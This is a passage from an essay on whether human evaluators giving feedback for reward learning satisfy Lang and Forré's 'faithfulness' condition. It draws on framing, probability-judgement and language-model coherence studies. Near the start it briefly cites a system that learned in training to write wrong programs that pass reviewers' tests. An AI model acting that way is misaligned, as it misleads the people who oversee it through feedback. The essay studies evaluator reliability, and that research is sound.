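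None of these errors shows a violation of faithfulness. In both studies, people judged whether an answer or program was correct. We can treat correctness as a single feature with a strength of 1 or 0, so any probability between 0 and 1 is coherent. Someone who knew only that the model was right three times out of four might give each of its answers a 0.75 probability of being correct. Those probabilities would be correct on average, even though the person would favour the wrong answer to a quarter of the questions.

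An evaluator's beliefs can also become less accurate without any change in how they reason. Suppose a student concludes that a program is probably correct because it passes their tests. This inference is good if wrong programs nearly always fail those tests, but poor once the system has learned during training to write wrong programs that pass. The student's belief may have been correct on average before training, and coherent but no longer correct on average afterwards, but it is faithful in both cases.

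Asking about more features does not necessarily reveal a violation. A participant who gave each of two competing answers a probability of 0.7 would be incoherent, since exactly one answer is right. But the possible feature strengths, (1,0) and (0,1), span the whole plane, so the participant would still be faithful. To detect a violation, an experimenter has to ask about features that are linearly dependent, such as the total number of bugs and the number of each kind. Wen and colleagues asked only whether each output was correct, so no answer from their evaluators could have violated the condition.

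## Should a reasonable evaluator satisfy the condition?

Lang and Forré consider faithfulness "philosophically reasonable". They argue that reward functions with equal returns agree on the value of every possible trajectory. Since an observation gives the evaluator information about what happened in the environment, it would be reasonable for these reward functions to agree on the value of every observation too.

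### The argument

The argument has two premises:

1. An observation matters to the evaluator only because of what it reveals about the trajectory.
2. Reward functions with equal returns value every possible trajectory alike.

The second premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first. For the conclusion to follow, the first premise has to mean that a reward function influences an evaluation only through the returns it gives to trajectories. Lang and Forré prove that faithfulness amounts to exactly this. A belief model is faithful if and only if there are numbers Y(o, ξ), the same for all reward functions in V, such that

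evaluation(o) = Σ Y(o, ξ) G(ξ)

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories.

The reviewer who believes (1,0,1) about the program with both bugs gives it the return of the program with one ordinary bug, so Y is 1 for the latter and 0 for the other three programs. The reviewer who believes (2,1,0) about the program with both bugs gives it −1 under (0,−1,−1) and −2 under (−1,0,0). Each of the four programs has the same return under both, so no calculation from the returns can produce both −1 and −2.

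Both reward functions subtract one point per bug, but one applies the penalty to the feature "all bugs" and the other to the feature for that kind of bug. If reviewers care about the programs and not about how bugs are categorized, both functions express the same attitude, and the mark should not depend on which one reviewers use.

The argument does not require the weights Y to be probabilities, so it supports faithfulness but not coherence.

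### Two older principles

Under a similar principle in decision theory, two options are equally good if they have the same outcome in every possible state of the world. Each trajectory can be treated as a state, and each reward function as a contract that pays the trajectory's return, like one of de Finetti's bets. Two reward functions that give every trajectory the same return are then contracts that pay the same amount in every state, so they should have the same price whatever the evaluator has observed.

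Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, discuss a stronger principle called cancellation, under which people should ignore any state in which their options have the same outcome. If the outcomes are the same in every state, there is no reason left to prefer either option. The main argument for cancellation is that only one state will occur, so it makes sense to compare options state by state.

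Faithfulness requires a weaker assumption than cancellation, which many theorists reject because thoughtful people seem to violate it in puzzles by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg. Tversky and Kahneman point out that all theories that describe options as random variables (quantities whose value depends on the state) assume that different representations of the same random variable should be treated the same. Two contracts with equal returns are the same random variable, so under this assumption they should be treated the same.

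This assumption is a case of *invariance*, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman rank invariance above cancellation and say that all theorists accept it. They count two descriptions as the same problem if the person would agree on reflection that they are.

In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1981) calls this property extensionality, a term from logic, and describes it as so elementary a part of rationality that people hardly notice it. In his example, a consumer's income and all prices double at the same time. The consumer can afford exactly the same goods as before, so economists assume they will buy the same goods. Adding a zero-return reward function to R likewise changes only the description of the evaluator's values.

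### Framing experiments

People often violate invariance. The best-known demonstration is the Asian disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants imagined that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and they chose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

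Expertise does little to prevent framing effects. In an experiment Arrow reports, 84 per cent of physicians preferred surgery to radiation therapy for certain cancers when they saw survival rates, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw the corresponding death rates.

The disease result has held up fairly well, although the effect is smaller than it first appeared. Gaines reports in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025) that a joint replication by 36 teams found an effect between 53 and 67 per cent of the original size. He gave a COVID-19 version to 1,000 Americans in 2020 and found a difference of only about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But most of the 11 other 2020 estimates he collected were at least as large as the joint replication's.

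Some researchers suspected that the descriptions were not equivalent. David Mandel argued that the effect came from ambiguous wording, since "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested more precise wording in *Exactly* (2013) and still found the effect. DeKay and Dou found in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024) that the effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions mention the good outcomes, the bad ones or both.

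*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated this experiment with 1,697 people. For 477 of them, the description of each option gave both the good and the bad outcomes. A framing effect remained in this group, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

It is harder to say what these experiments imply about faithfulness. Let the features be the number of people saved, the number who die and the number at risk. The first two always add up to the third, so (1,1,−1) is a zero-return reward function. So (1,0,0), which counts the people saved, has the same returns as (0,−1,1), which subtracts the deaths from the number at risk. The certain programme has feature strengths (200,400,600). The risky one has the same strengths on average, so an evaluator who believed these averages would be indifferent between the programmes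 under either reward function.

Now suppose the wording determines which of the two reward functions people use. To prefer the certain programme when they count lives saved, they must believe the risky one saves fewer than 200 people, and to prefer the risky programme when they count deaths, they must believe it leads to fewer than 400 deaths. In any single belief about the risky programme that fits both preferences, lives saved and deaths therefore add up to less than 600, which violates faithfulness. For example, the belief (150,350,600) fits both preferences, but its first two numbers add up to only 500.

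However, the result could instead arise because people value outcomes non-linearly, as Tversky and Kahneman suggest. Each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, and each additional death adds less harm, so people avoid gambles over lives saved and accept gambles over deaths. Tversky and Kahneman note that invariance would hold if people ranked options by expected value. Lang and Forré's framework assumes that evaluations are linear. If this explanation is right, that assumption is wrong, whatever people believe about the features.

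Third, people might form different beliefs from the two descriptions. This would be compatible with faithfulness, which compares two reward functions on one observation and does not require an evaluator to draw the same conclusion from two observations. For example, a reviewer might miss a security bug when the code is on one long line and notice it when the code is neatly indented. Both beliefs can be faithful, even though the layout should make no difference.

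The experiments show that people fail to treat equivalent descriptions alike even in simple problems, so it is risky to assume that they will treat equivalent reward functions alike. But the experiments don't establish that people violate faithfulness.

Framing experiments also provide some evidence that people accept invariance as a standard. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the same people both versions of the disease problem and discussed the conflict with them, many wanted to keep both preferences but also wanted to be consistent. Another experiment offered two lotteries, one of which was at least as good for every colour of marble that might be drawn. All 88 participants chose the better lottery. The researchers then merged colours with the same prize, which left the possible winnings unchanged but made the lotteries harder to compare. This time, 58 per cent of 124 participants chose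 the worse lottery. People seem to follow such rules when they can see that the rules apply.

### What the evaluator thinks is possible

Lang and Forré qualify the first premise of their argument by saying that the conclusion is reasonable insofar as observations give information about the actual environment. But an evaluator may have the wrong environment in mind.

In the two-route environment, the features are the steps start–m, m–goal, start–n and n–goal. Suppose an evaluator sees one clip of the system leaving for m and another of it arriving at the goal from n, perhaps because someone mixed up two recordings. The evaluator thinks m and n are connected and believes the features are (1,0,0,1). The evaluation is then 1 under R = (1,0,0,0) and 0 under R′ = (0,1,0,0). R and R′ give equal returns on both routes, so the evaluator violates faithfulness.

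But the evaluator hasn't reasoned badly. In an environment where the system could cross from m to n, the route in this belief would be possible, with a return of 1 under R and 0 under R′. The two reward functions would no longer give equal returns, so a reasonable person would expect evaluations under them to differ.

The natural reply is to weaken the condition so that it requires equal evaluations only when two reward functions give equal returns on every trajectory the evaluator considers possible. This is all we can demand of someone's reasoning, and the evaluator who believes in the crossing meets this weaker condition.

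The weaker condition often implies the original one. Suppose an evaluator considers too few trajectories possible, for example because they have never heard of the n route. Their beliefs are then weighted sums of (1,1,0,0) alone, so those beliefs are faithful. The beliefs of any evaluator who only overlooks possible trajectories are also faithful. A reasonable evaluator can violate the original condition only by considering an impossible trajectory possible, and only if that trajectory's feature strengths are not a weighted sum of those of possible trajectories.

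However, even a small probability of the crossing is enough to violate the condition. Suppose the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that the system took the m route and gives the crossing a probability of 10 per cent. The belief is then (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1), and the evaluations are 1 under R and 0.9 under R′. The violation is small because the probability is small, but only an evaluator who ruled out the crossing would satisfy the condition exactly, and it would be unreasonable for someone new to an environment to be that certain.

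People do seem to act on mistaken ideas of how an environment works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The team assumed that each action was close to the best one under the physics the player had in mind, and used an algorithm to search for the physics that best explained the actions. The best fit was a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one.

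The team then used this version to help the players. For each action a player took, a program worked out where it would have taken the spacecraft under the inferred physics, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. Players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

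False beliefs are not the only explanation. The assistance also reduced the average speed by 30 per cent, which would help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it is too hard to calculate with the real one.

In a separate simulation, the researchers gave an artificial user false beliefs about how its actions moved it around a grid. A standard algorithm that assumed the user knew the real rules failed to learn what the user wanted. The algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used the researchers' estimate of the user's beliefs instead.

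These experiments concern people and simulated users who act, not people who judge others' behaviour. They make it plausible that evaluators also misunderstand environments, but not every such misunderstanding violates faithfulness. For example, a viewer who underestimates gravity might see the spacecraft descend too fast and still expect a soft landing. This belief is wrong but faithful, because soft landings are possible.

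### Features that coincide without the evaluator knowing

Even someone who knows exactly how an environment works may not know everything that follows from that knowledge. Suppose a system draws triangles, and the features are "equilateral" (all sides equal) and "equiangular" (all angles equal). A triangle has one of these properties exactly when it has the other, so the only possible feature strengths are (0,0) and (1,1). An evaluator who finds sides easier to compare than angles might believe the strengths are (0.9, 0.6). Their evaluation is then 0.9 under the reward function (1,0) and 0.6 under (0,1), although the two reward functions have equal returns.

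Philosophers know this as the problem of *logical omniscience*. Standard probability theory requires people to be certain of every logical truth and to give equivalent statements the same probability, whether or not they have noticed the equivalence. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) illustrates this with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would need to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

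Hacking proposed that people need to be certain of a logical truth only if they know that it is one. Daniel Garber and Robbie Williams later developed similar views, in which the relevant possibilities are those the person hasn't ruled out. Other philosophers keep the full requirement of certainty about every logical truth, but as a description of an ideally rational person whom nobody has to match in practice.

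The usual argument for the full requirement is that an evaluator who violates it can be made to take a guaranteed loss, as in de Finetti's theorem. We could sell the evaluator a ticket that pays 1 if the triangle is equilateral, for 0.9, and buy one from them that pays 1 if it is equiangular, for 0.6. The payments on the tickets always cancel, so we would keep 0.3 whatever the triangle looked like. But to see that the trade is safe, we would have to know that a triangle is equilateral exactly when it is equiangular. The evaluator doesn't know this, so they can't tell the trade from an ordinary bet.

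If we adopt Hacking's approach, the evaluator only has to respect the feature dependencies they know about. This is the same fix as for false beliefs about the environment. As long as the evaluator can't rule out a triangle with equal sides and unequal angles, the possibilities include (1,0), and (0.9, 0.6) doesn't violate the condition. But evaluators can discover a theorem by thinking, whereas they have to look or ask to discover the layout of an environment, so it is fairer to expect them to respect simple dependencies, such as a total that should equal the sum of its parts.

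Harder cases are likely to matter when people supervise capable systems. Lang and Forré mention an evaluator who has to judge an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture but lacks the competence to tell whether it is correct. If the conjecture is false, no attempted proof can be correct, so the feature "correct" has a strength of zero on every possible trajectory. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the proof is correct then violates faithfulness. If the conjecture is true and the system can prove it, the same belief is faithful. Even a careful evaluator could not know whether they satisfy the condition without settling the conjecture.

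### Descriptions as reasons

In both objections, the evaluator doesn't know that two reward functions have equal returns. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that invariance can fail even for people who know that two descriptions refer to the same thing. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he discusses Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez thinks that such conflicting preferences can be rational because each description draws attention to something that matters.

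To express this in a belief model, let the features be "obeys Artemis" and "kills his daughter". The sacrifice has feature strengths (1,1) and refusal has (0,0), so (1,−1) is a zero-return reward function. When Agamemnon thinks of the sacrifice only as obedience, he evaluates it using (1,0) instead of (1,1), which violates faithfulness.

Looking at one consideration at a time is a reasonable way to think about a difficult choice, since it may be the only way to give each its due. It is less clear that an evaluator should reach a final judgment this way. The reward function has a weight for each of the two considerations, so the model can represent everything Agamemnon cares about. An overall evaluation that includes only one of them leaves out something he knows to be true and important. Bermúdez's example therefore seems to justify evaluators who change their minds as they deliberate, but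 not a final mark that depends on the description.

A related objection comes from *hyperintensionality*, the idea that some concepts distinguish between things that necessarily go together. Belief is the standard example, since someone can believe that a triangle has equal sides without believing that it has equal angles. Valuing may be similar. Someone might value a triangle's equal sides without caring about its angles, and so differ from someone who values the equal angles, even if both understand that a triangle with one always has the other.

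Faithfulness allows this difference. The first person can have the reward function (1,0) and the second (0,1), as long as they evaluate each triangle alike. If the system could also draw four-sided figures, their reasons would lead to different evaluations, because a rhombus has equal sides but can have unequal angles. The two reward functions would then no longer have equal returns, so the condition wouldn't require the two people to agree.

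### When values influence beliefs

So far, we have assumed, as Lang and Forré do, that people with different values would form the same beliefs from the same observation. The *halo effect*, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is evidence that they might not. People who have a good overall impression of someone also tend to rate that person's particular qualities more highly. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview in which the same lecturer, speaking with the same accent, was either warm or cold. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing.

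Similarly, a reviewer who dislikes a program might find more bugs in it. Suppose they overestimate every bug count by 10 per cent for each point the program's return is below zero. The program with both bugs has a return of −2 under (0,−1,−1), so they believe the counts are (2.4, 1.2, 1.2) instead of (2, 1, 1) and evaluate it at −2.4. If we double the reward function, the return is −4 and the overestimate is 40 per cent, so they evaluate the program at −5.6. A linear model would give twice −2.4, or −4.8. The framework can't represent this reviewer with a single feature belief, so the definition of faithfulness does not apply.

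For this reviewer, reward functions with equal returns lead to equal evaluations. Under (−1,0,0), the return is also −2, the beliefs are also 20 per cent too high, and the evaluation is again −2.4. The bias depends only on the program's overall value, which is the same under both reward functions.

A bias about particular features can instead make evaluations differ even when the returns are equal. Suppose another reviewer is suspicious and adds 0.1 to each bug count that they penalize. Under (0,−1,−1), they believe (2, 1.1, 1.1) and evaluate the program at −2.2. Under (−1,0,0), they believe (2.1, 1, 1) and evaluate it at −2.1. So when values influence beliefs, linearity can fail while the idea behind faithfulness still holds, or both can fail.

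Each evaluator has only one set of values, and therefore only one set of beliefs, but the evaluator's values are unknown to the learner, which has to predict what feedback each candidate reward function would produce. If beliefs change with values, those predictions require a model of how they change. Developers could avoid part of the problem by dividing the work, so that the people who count bugs don't know how much each kind matters to the people who set the weights.

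### A norm or an assumption

A weaker norm survives these objections. A reasonable evaluator should give equal evaluations under two reward functions if they know the two agree on everything that might have happened. This norm is useful even when people break it, because it gives them a way to check their own work. The reviewer who believes (2,1,0) can see that the total doesn't equal the sum of the two kinds of bug and read the code again, without anyone telling them the right answer.

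If a learner assumes that evaluators are faithful and they aren't, the assumption is false even if their failure is excusable. The assumption also requires them to meet the original condition, which involves the real environment and all its logical consequences, rather than the weaker version that we can fairly expect people to meet.

Tversky and Kahneman reached a similar conclusion about invariance. Economists had responded to earlier violations of rational choice by relaxing the theory to fit people's behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman thought this couldn't work for invariance, because a theory of rational choice requires it and people don't obey it. They concluded that no single theory could describe both how people should choose and how they do.

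Lang and Forré likewise treat faithfulness as reasonable without assuming it. Many of the belief models in their paper are faithful, but this follows from how they define the models, not from evidence about people. They don't assume faithfulness in general because human evaluators don't necessarily have beliefs that are "this rational", and because the rest of their theory doesn't need it.

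## Do people's judgements of features add up as the features do?

Marks alone cannot show that an evaluator violates faithfulness. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", can fit any marks. The feature's true strength is the return, and its believed strength is the mark. A single feature can be redundant only if every return is zero, so otherwise this model is faithful whatever the marks are. In the example with four programs, a reviewer with the reward function (0,−1,−1) gives the program with both bugs −1 whether they believe its feature strengths are (2,1,0) or (1,0,1), but only (2,1,0) violates faithfulness.

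An experimenter therefore needs more than one set of marks. They can have people mark the same behaviour under different reward functions, or ask people how strongly they believe each feature is present.

### Marking under two schemes

Each person has only one set of values, so the experimenter would have to assign the reward functions as marking schemes. Half of the reviewers could subtract a point for every bug, while the other half subtract a point for every security bug and a point for every other bug. These schemes give equal returns, so faithful reviewers should give equal marks under both, while reviewers who believe (2,1,0) would give different marks.

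Reviewers should read the code before they see the scheme. Otherwise those who know that it deducts points for security bugs may look harder for them, and the marks could differ even if everyone was faithful.

This condition can be tested without asking any reviewer to mark a program twice. If every reviewer's belief is a weighted sum of true feature strengths, the average of their beliefs is one too. Two randomly chosen groups should then give the same average mark, apart from chance, so a reliable difference means that at least some reviewers violate the condition. Equal averages don't show that every reviewer satisfies it, because violations can cancel. If half of the reviewers believe (2,1,0) and the other half believe (2,1,2), every reviewer violates the condition, but their average belief of (2,1,1) is exactly right.

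### Asking about the features

Asking for beliefs shows directly which numbers fail to add up. The experimenter picks features with a known sum, such as the three bug counts. Reviewers read a program and estimate each number in a separate question. The experimenter then calculates

total − security bugs − other bugs

This is the evaluation a reviewer would give under the zero-return reward function (1,−1,−1), so a faithful reviewer's result is zero.

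The way the experimenter asks the questions could create violations or hide them. If reviewers may only answer in whole numbers, someone who believes (1, 0.5, 0.5) might round up to (1, 1, 1), and the rounding would produce a result of −1. If all three questions are on one page, reviewers may simply add two answers to get the third, which wouldn't show whether their beliefs add up. And if reviewers don't know whether a crash that an attacker might exploit counts as a security bug, they may count it under both headings or neither.

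People also answer inconsistently from one occasion to the next, so a single nonzero result may be a slip. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, a study of language models, separates slips from stable errors by asking the same question in three wordings. The method would work for bug counts too. For each program, the experimenter calculates the result three times and takes the average and the variance. If σ² is the typical variance between wordings, an average of three still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3. The estimate of the stable part is therefore

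persistent size² = (mean of the squared averages) − σ²/3

with negative values counted as zero.

Suppose one reviewer's three results are −1, 0 and 1 for every program. The averages are 0 and the variance is 1, so the persistent size is zero. Another reviewer's results are −1.2, −0.9 and −0.9 for every program. The averages are −1 and the variance is only 0.03, so the persistent size is almost 1. A learner could deal with the first reviewer, but not the second, by collecting more answers. Reviewers may remember their earlier answers, unlike a language model that sees each question in a new session, so the experimenter would have to leave time between repetitions.

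### Judgements about the weather

Psychologists have collected judgements with this structure about the weather. Take two events, such as a day being cloudy (A) and a day being cold (B), and let the features be A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", where "or" includes both. The possible cases have these strengths:

- neither: (0,0,0,0)
- only A: (1,0,0,1)
- only B: (0,1,0,1)
- both: (1,1,1,1)

The reward function (1,1,−1,−1) has zero return in all four cases, so if someone's probabilities for the four features are faithful, the first two must have the same sum as the last two. The three features in the Linda example had no such dependency, because "A or B" was not among them.

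In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) used this combination to test whether people's judgements follow probability theory. They asked 83 people about 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold" or "thundery" and "sleety". About half estimated the probability of each kind of weather on a randomly selected day, and the others estimated how many days out of 100 would have it. The questions appeared one at a time in random order, and the answers ranged from 0 to 100.

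The combination averaged 0.66, very close to zero, although individual judgements were often incoherent. In 49 per cent of cases, participants rated "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts, and in 51 per cent they rated "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts. For example, someone might give 60 for cloudy, 40 for cold, 45 for both and 55 for either. These answers are incoherent, because "both" is rated above cold and "either" below cloudy, but they are still faithful, because 60 + 40 − 45 − 55 = 0.

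However, the combination was close to zero only on average. Its standard deviation was 27.1, so one person's answers about a single pair often missed zero by 20 or 30 points. The average is good enough for a learner if the errors are random and the learner can collect many judgements.

The result near zero does not show that people judged carefully, because giving the same answer to every question would also produce it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) observe in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that someone who answered this way would deviate from probability theory in much the same way as people do. If the answer is always 50, the combination is 50 + 50 − 50 − 50 = 0. Any other constant answer would also give zero, because the combination has as many plus signs as minus signs.

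Costello and Watts included combinations without this balance in their second experiment, which added the features "A but not B" and "B but not A". They asked 68 students about nine pairs of weather events and analysed the answers of 66. Every combination in the table has a true value of zero in every possible case, so each is a zero-return reward function.

| Combination | Sum of weights | Average result |
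|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
| A + (B but not A) − B − (A but not B) | 0 | 3.82 |
| A + (B but not A) − (A or B) | 1 | 25.37 |
| B + (A but not B) − (A or B) | 1 | 22.51 |
| (A but not B) + (A and B) − A | 1 | 26.50 |
| (B but not A) + (A and B) − B | 1 | 26.23 |
| (A but not B) + (B but not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2 | 48.74 |
| (A but not B) + (B but not A) + 2(A and B) − A − B | 2 | 52.72 |

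Combinations with equal numbers of plus and minus signs stay near zero, but the others are about 25 points too high for each extra plus sign. "Cold and windy" and "cold but not windy" together make up "cold", just as security bugs and other bugs together make up all bugs. On average, participants' probabilities for the two parts added up to about 26 points more than their probability for the whole. These judgements violate faithfulness, and averaging over participants does not remove the violation.

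Two of the printed averages do not fit the others. Subtracting the row with an average of 26.50 from the row with 26.23 leaves A + (B but not A) − B − (A but not B), so the average of that combination should be −0.27 instead of 3.82. The other rows similarly imply 22.24 instead of 25.37. Missing answers or a calculation error might explain this. Differences of this size hardly matter for results of 25 or 50 points, but Costello and Watts also report an average of −0.01 over all values of the two balanced combinations, which would be about −2 if −0.27 replaced 3.82.

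### Noise that does not average out

Costello and Watts explain the whole pattern by random errors of memory. In their account, people estimate how likely a cold day is by recalling days and counting the cold ones, but they misread each day with a small probability d. Some cold days then count as not cold, and some days that weren't cold count as cold. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

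P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

Errors of this kind pull estimates towards the middle of the scale. If 10 per cent of the days a person remembers were icy and d = 0.25, their estimate would be 30 per cent on average, because there are many more non-icy days to misread as icy than icy days to overlook.

Under the formula, the true proportions contribute nothing to the average evaluation of a zero-return reward function, because their weighted sum is zero. What remains is d times each feature's weight, so the average evaluation is d times the sum of the weights. This is zero for balanced combinations, d for those with one extra plus sign and 2d for those with two. The table fits this well with d of about 0.25, which puts the average answer about halfway between a coherent probability and 50 per cent.

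Whether this average person counts as faithful depends on the list of features. If the list contains only A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", the noise adds d to each strength. This has the same effect as moving a probability of d to the case "both" and another d to the case "neither", so the average belief is coherent. But if the list also includes "A but not B", the noise adds d to both "A and B" and "A but not B". No possible case has both features, so the average belief violates the condition.

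Costello and Watts also estimated d for each participant from the six unbalanced combinations. The estimates agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.79, though some of this agreement is automatic because the combinations share terms. Participants with a higher d rated "A and B" above one of its parts more often (a correlation of 0.57), as we would expect if random errors were responsible.

Costello and Watts conclude that people reason according to probability theory and that their judgements deviate from it only because of noise. This may be right about the mechanism, but a learner still receives the noisy judgements. Collecting more of them cannot remove the bias, because the noise shifts their average away from the true value. In a test with repeated questions, this bias would appear as part of the persistent error, even though its cause is random.

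Even the balanced combinations can fail. A later version of the account, described by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, allows people to make more errors with "and" and "or" than with single events. If the error rate is higher by e for these, the average of A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) is

2e(P(A) + P(B) − 1)

This is below zero for two rare events and above zero for two common ones. If e is 0.05 and the two probabilities add up to 0.4, the result is −0.06, or −6 points. Zhu and colleagues note that the results for individual pairs of events deviate predictably from zero in experiments, so the average near zero partly depends on which pairs the experimenter chose.

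### A reason to be incoherent

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater reach the same averages from a different starting point. They suppose that people remember or imagine only a few cases, called samples, and do not fully trust them. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut, and imagines it hitting, should not conclude that every throw hits. In their model, people therefore adjust the count with a *prior*, an assumption about what probabilities are usually like. In the simplest version, people add β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the N cases they have sampled.

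With β = 1 and the single successful throw, the estimates are:

- hitting the coconut: (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3
- hitting it and knocking it off: (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3
- hitting it without knocking it off: (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 1/3

The last two estimates should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Each estimate is more sensible than the 1, 1 and 0 that come from counting alone, but together they violate faithfulness. Zhu and colleagues argue that the more sensible estimates justify the loss of coherence, because people who draw new samples for each question would rarely be coherent anyway.

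On average, this *Bayesian sampler* estimates the probability of an event as

N/(N + 2β) · P + β/(N + 2β)

which is the noise formula with d = β/(N + 2β). For single events and for events joined by "and" or "or", average judgements therefore cannot tell the two accounts apart. Zhu and colleagues separated them with conditional probabilities, such as the probability of frost on an icy day. In two experiments, they found that the sampler predicted average judgements better. Which account better predicts the spread of individual answers depends on how many samples people draw.

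A violation as large as 25 points is somewhat hard to explain with the sampler. If β is 1, d is 0.25 when people draw two samples, which seems plausible. But Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" or "fair chance", and got 0.27. With that prior, even a person who draws a single sample would have a d of only about 0.18.

Which account is right matters for improving feedback. In the sampler account, people who consider more cases should violate the condition less. With β = 1, going from 2 samples to 18 reduces d from 0.25 to 0.05. In the simple noise account, people misread the same share of cases however many they recall, so considering more would not reduce the average violation.

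A third account, the quantum probability model, uses mathematics from quantum physics. Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, compared it with the noise account in four experiments. Each account predicts that people's estimates will agree with probability theory for a different set of combinations.

### Wholes and parts

In all of these accounts, people estimate the probability of an event, even if badly. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people instead judge descriptions of events. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" refer to the same event, but people usually consider the longer description more likely. Tversky and Koehler called listing the parts in this way *unpacking* a description. They also found *subadditivity*, meaning that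 people give a category a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts.

In their theory, each description has some support, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. People judge the probability of a hypothesis as its share of the total support for it and its alternative. Suppose "this program has a bug" and "this program has no bug" each have a support of 2 for some reviewer. The reviewer then gives the bug a probability of 2/(2 + 2) = 50 per cent. If "a memory error, a logic error or some other bug" brings more ways to go wrong to mind, and so has a support of 3, the reviewer gives that description a probability of 3/(3 + 2) = 60 per cent.

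If we treat the two descriptions as features, they have equal strengths for every possible program, so (1,−1) is a zero-return reward function. The reviewer's evaluation under it is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which violates faithfulness.

A description might hint at what is likely, because participants could assume that the experimenter mentioned drowning because it was common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had participants take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that number of children. The experimenter did not choose the digit, so it could not hint at the answer. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

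Later studies found that unpacking also raises the perceived chance of product failures and of particular outcomes of financial audits and trials. But Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which unpacking a category into unusual examples made it seem less likely. In their sampling explanation, typical examples make further cases easier to think of, while unusual ones lead people to search for cases that are hard to find. In a code review, a checklist of common security flaws might therefore raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the code has a security flaw, while a list of obscure ones might lower it.

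Shares of total support always add up to 1, so the probabilities people give to a hypothesis and its negation should sum to 100 per cent. The noise account makes the same prediction for averages, because one estimate rises as much as the other falls. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below 100 per cent, which neither account explains in its original form.

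The direction and size of the violation thus depend on the question, which makes the violation hard for a learner to correct for. If the parts always exceeded the whole by 25 points, the learner could include this constant in the feature beliefs. But the learner would need much more information to predict how each description affects each evaluator.

An evaluator's answers could also violate the condition even if each belief was faithful when they held it. If a question about drowning reminds someone of drowning, their belief may change before the next answer, and the violation would come only from combining answers given at different moments. Experiments that ask for feature strengths cannot fully exclude this. Comparing two marking schemes is a better way to exclude it, because reviewers could finish reading and form a view before anyone mentions a category, though the scheme might still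 prompt them to reconsider.

### Language models as evaluators

Human judgements are expensive, so researchers sometimes use automated stand-ins, as Wen and colleagues did in training. A language model used in place of human evaluators can show whether people satisfy faithfulness only if its judgements depart from additivity in the same ways as theirs.

Older models did resemble people in this respect. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2 about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather in 2025 and half about politics and society, such as whether Greece would have left the EU. They calculated the same combinations as Costello and Watts. In all four models, as in people, how far a combination deviated from zero depended on its balance of plus and minus signs. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model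 to predict the next word leads it to combine evidence with a prior, much as the Bayesian sampler does.

Newer models are very different from each other. Potash tested seven of them in 2026 on a related rule, the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z)

In one group of questions, a model reads an inspection log for a machine with one of three possible faults and directly estimates the probability of an event X. In separate sessions, it estimates the probability of each fault z and of X given each fault. Combining these answers should reproduce the direct estimate.

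This is not quite a test of faithfulness, because the combination multiplies two answers, while a reward function can only add feature strengths. A faithful evaluator's direct estimates of "X and z" would add up to P(X), but Potash calculates these values from two other answers instead of asking for them. A gap may therefore mean that the model misjudges how X depends on the fault, even if its direct estimates would add up.

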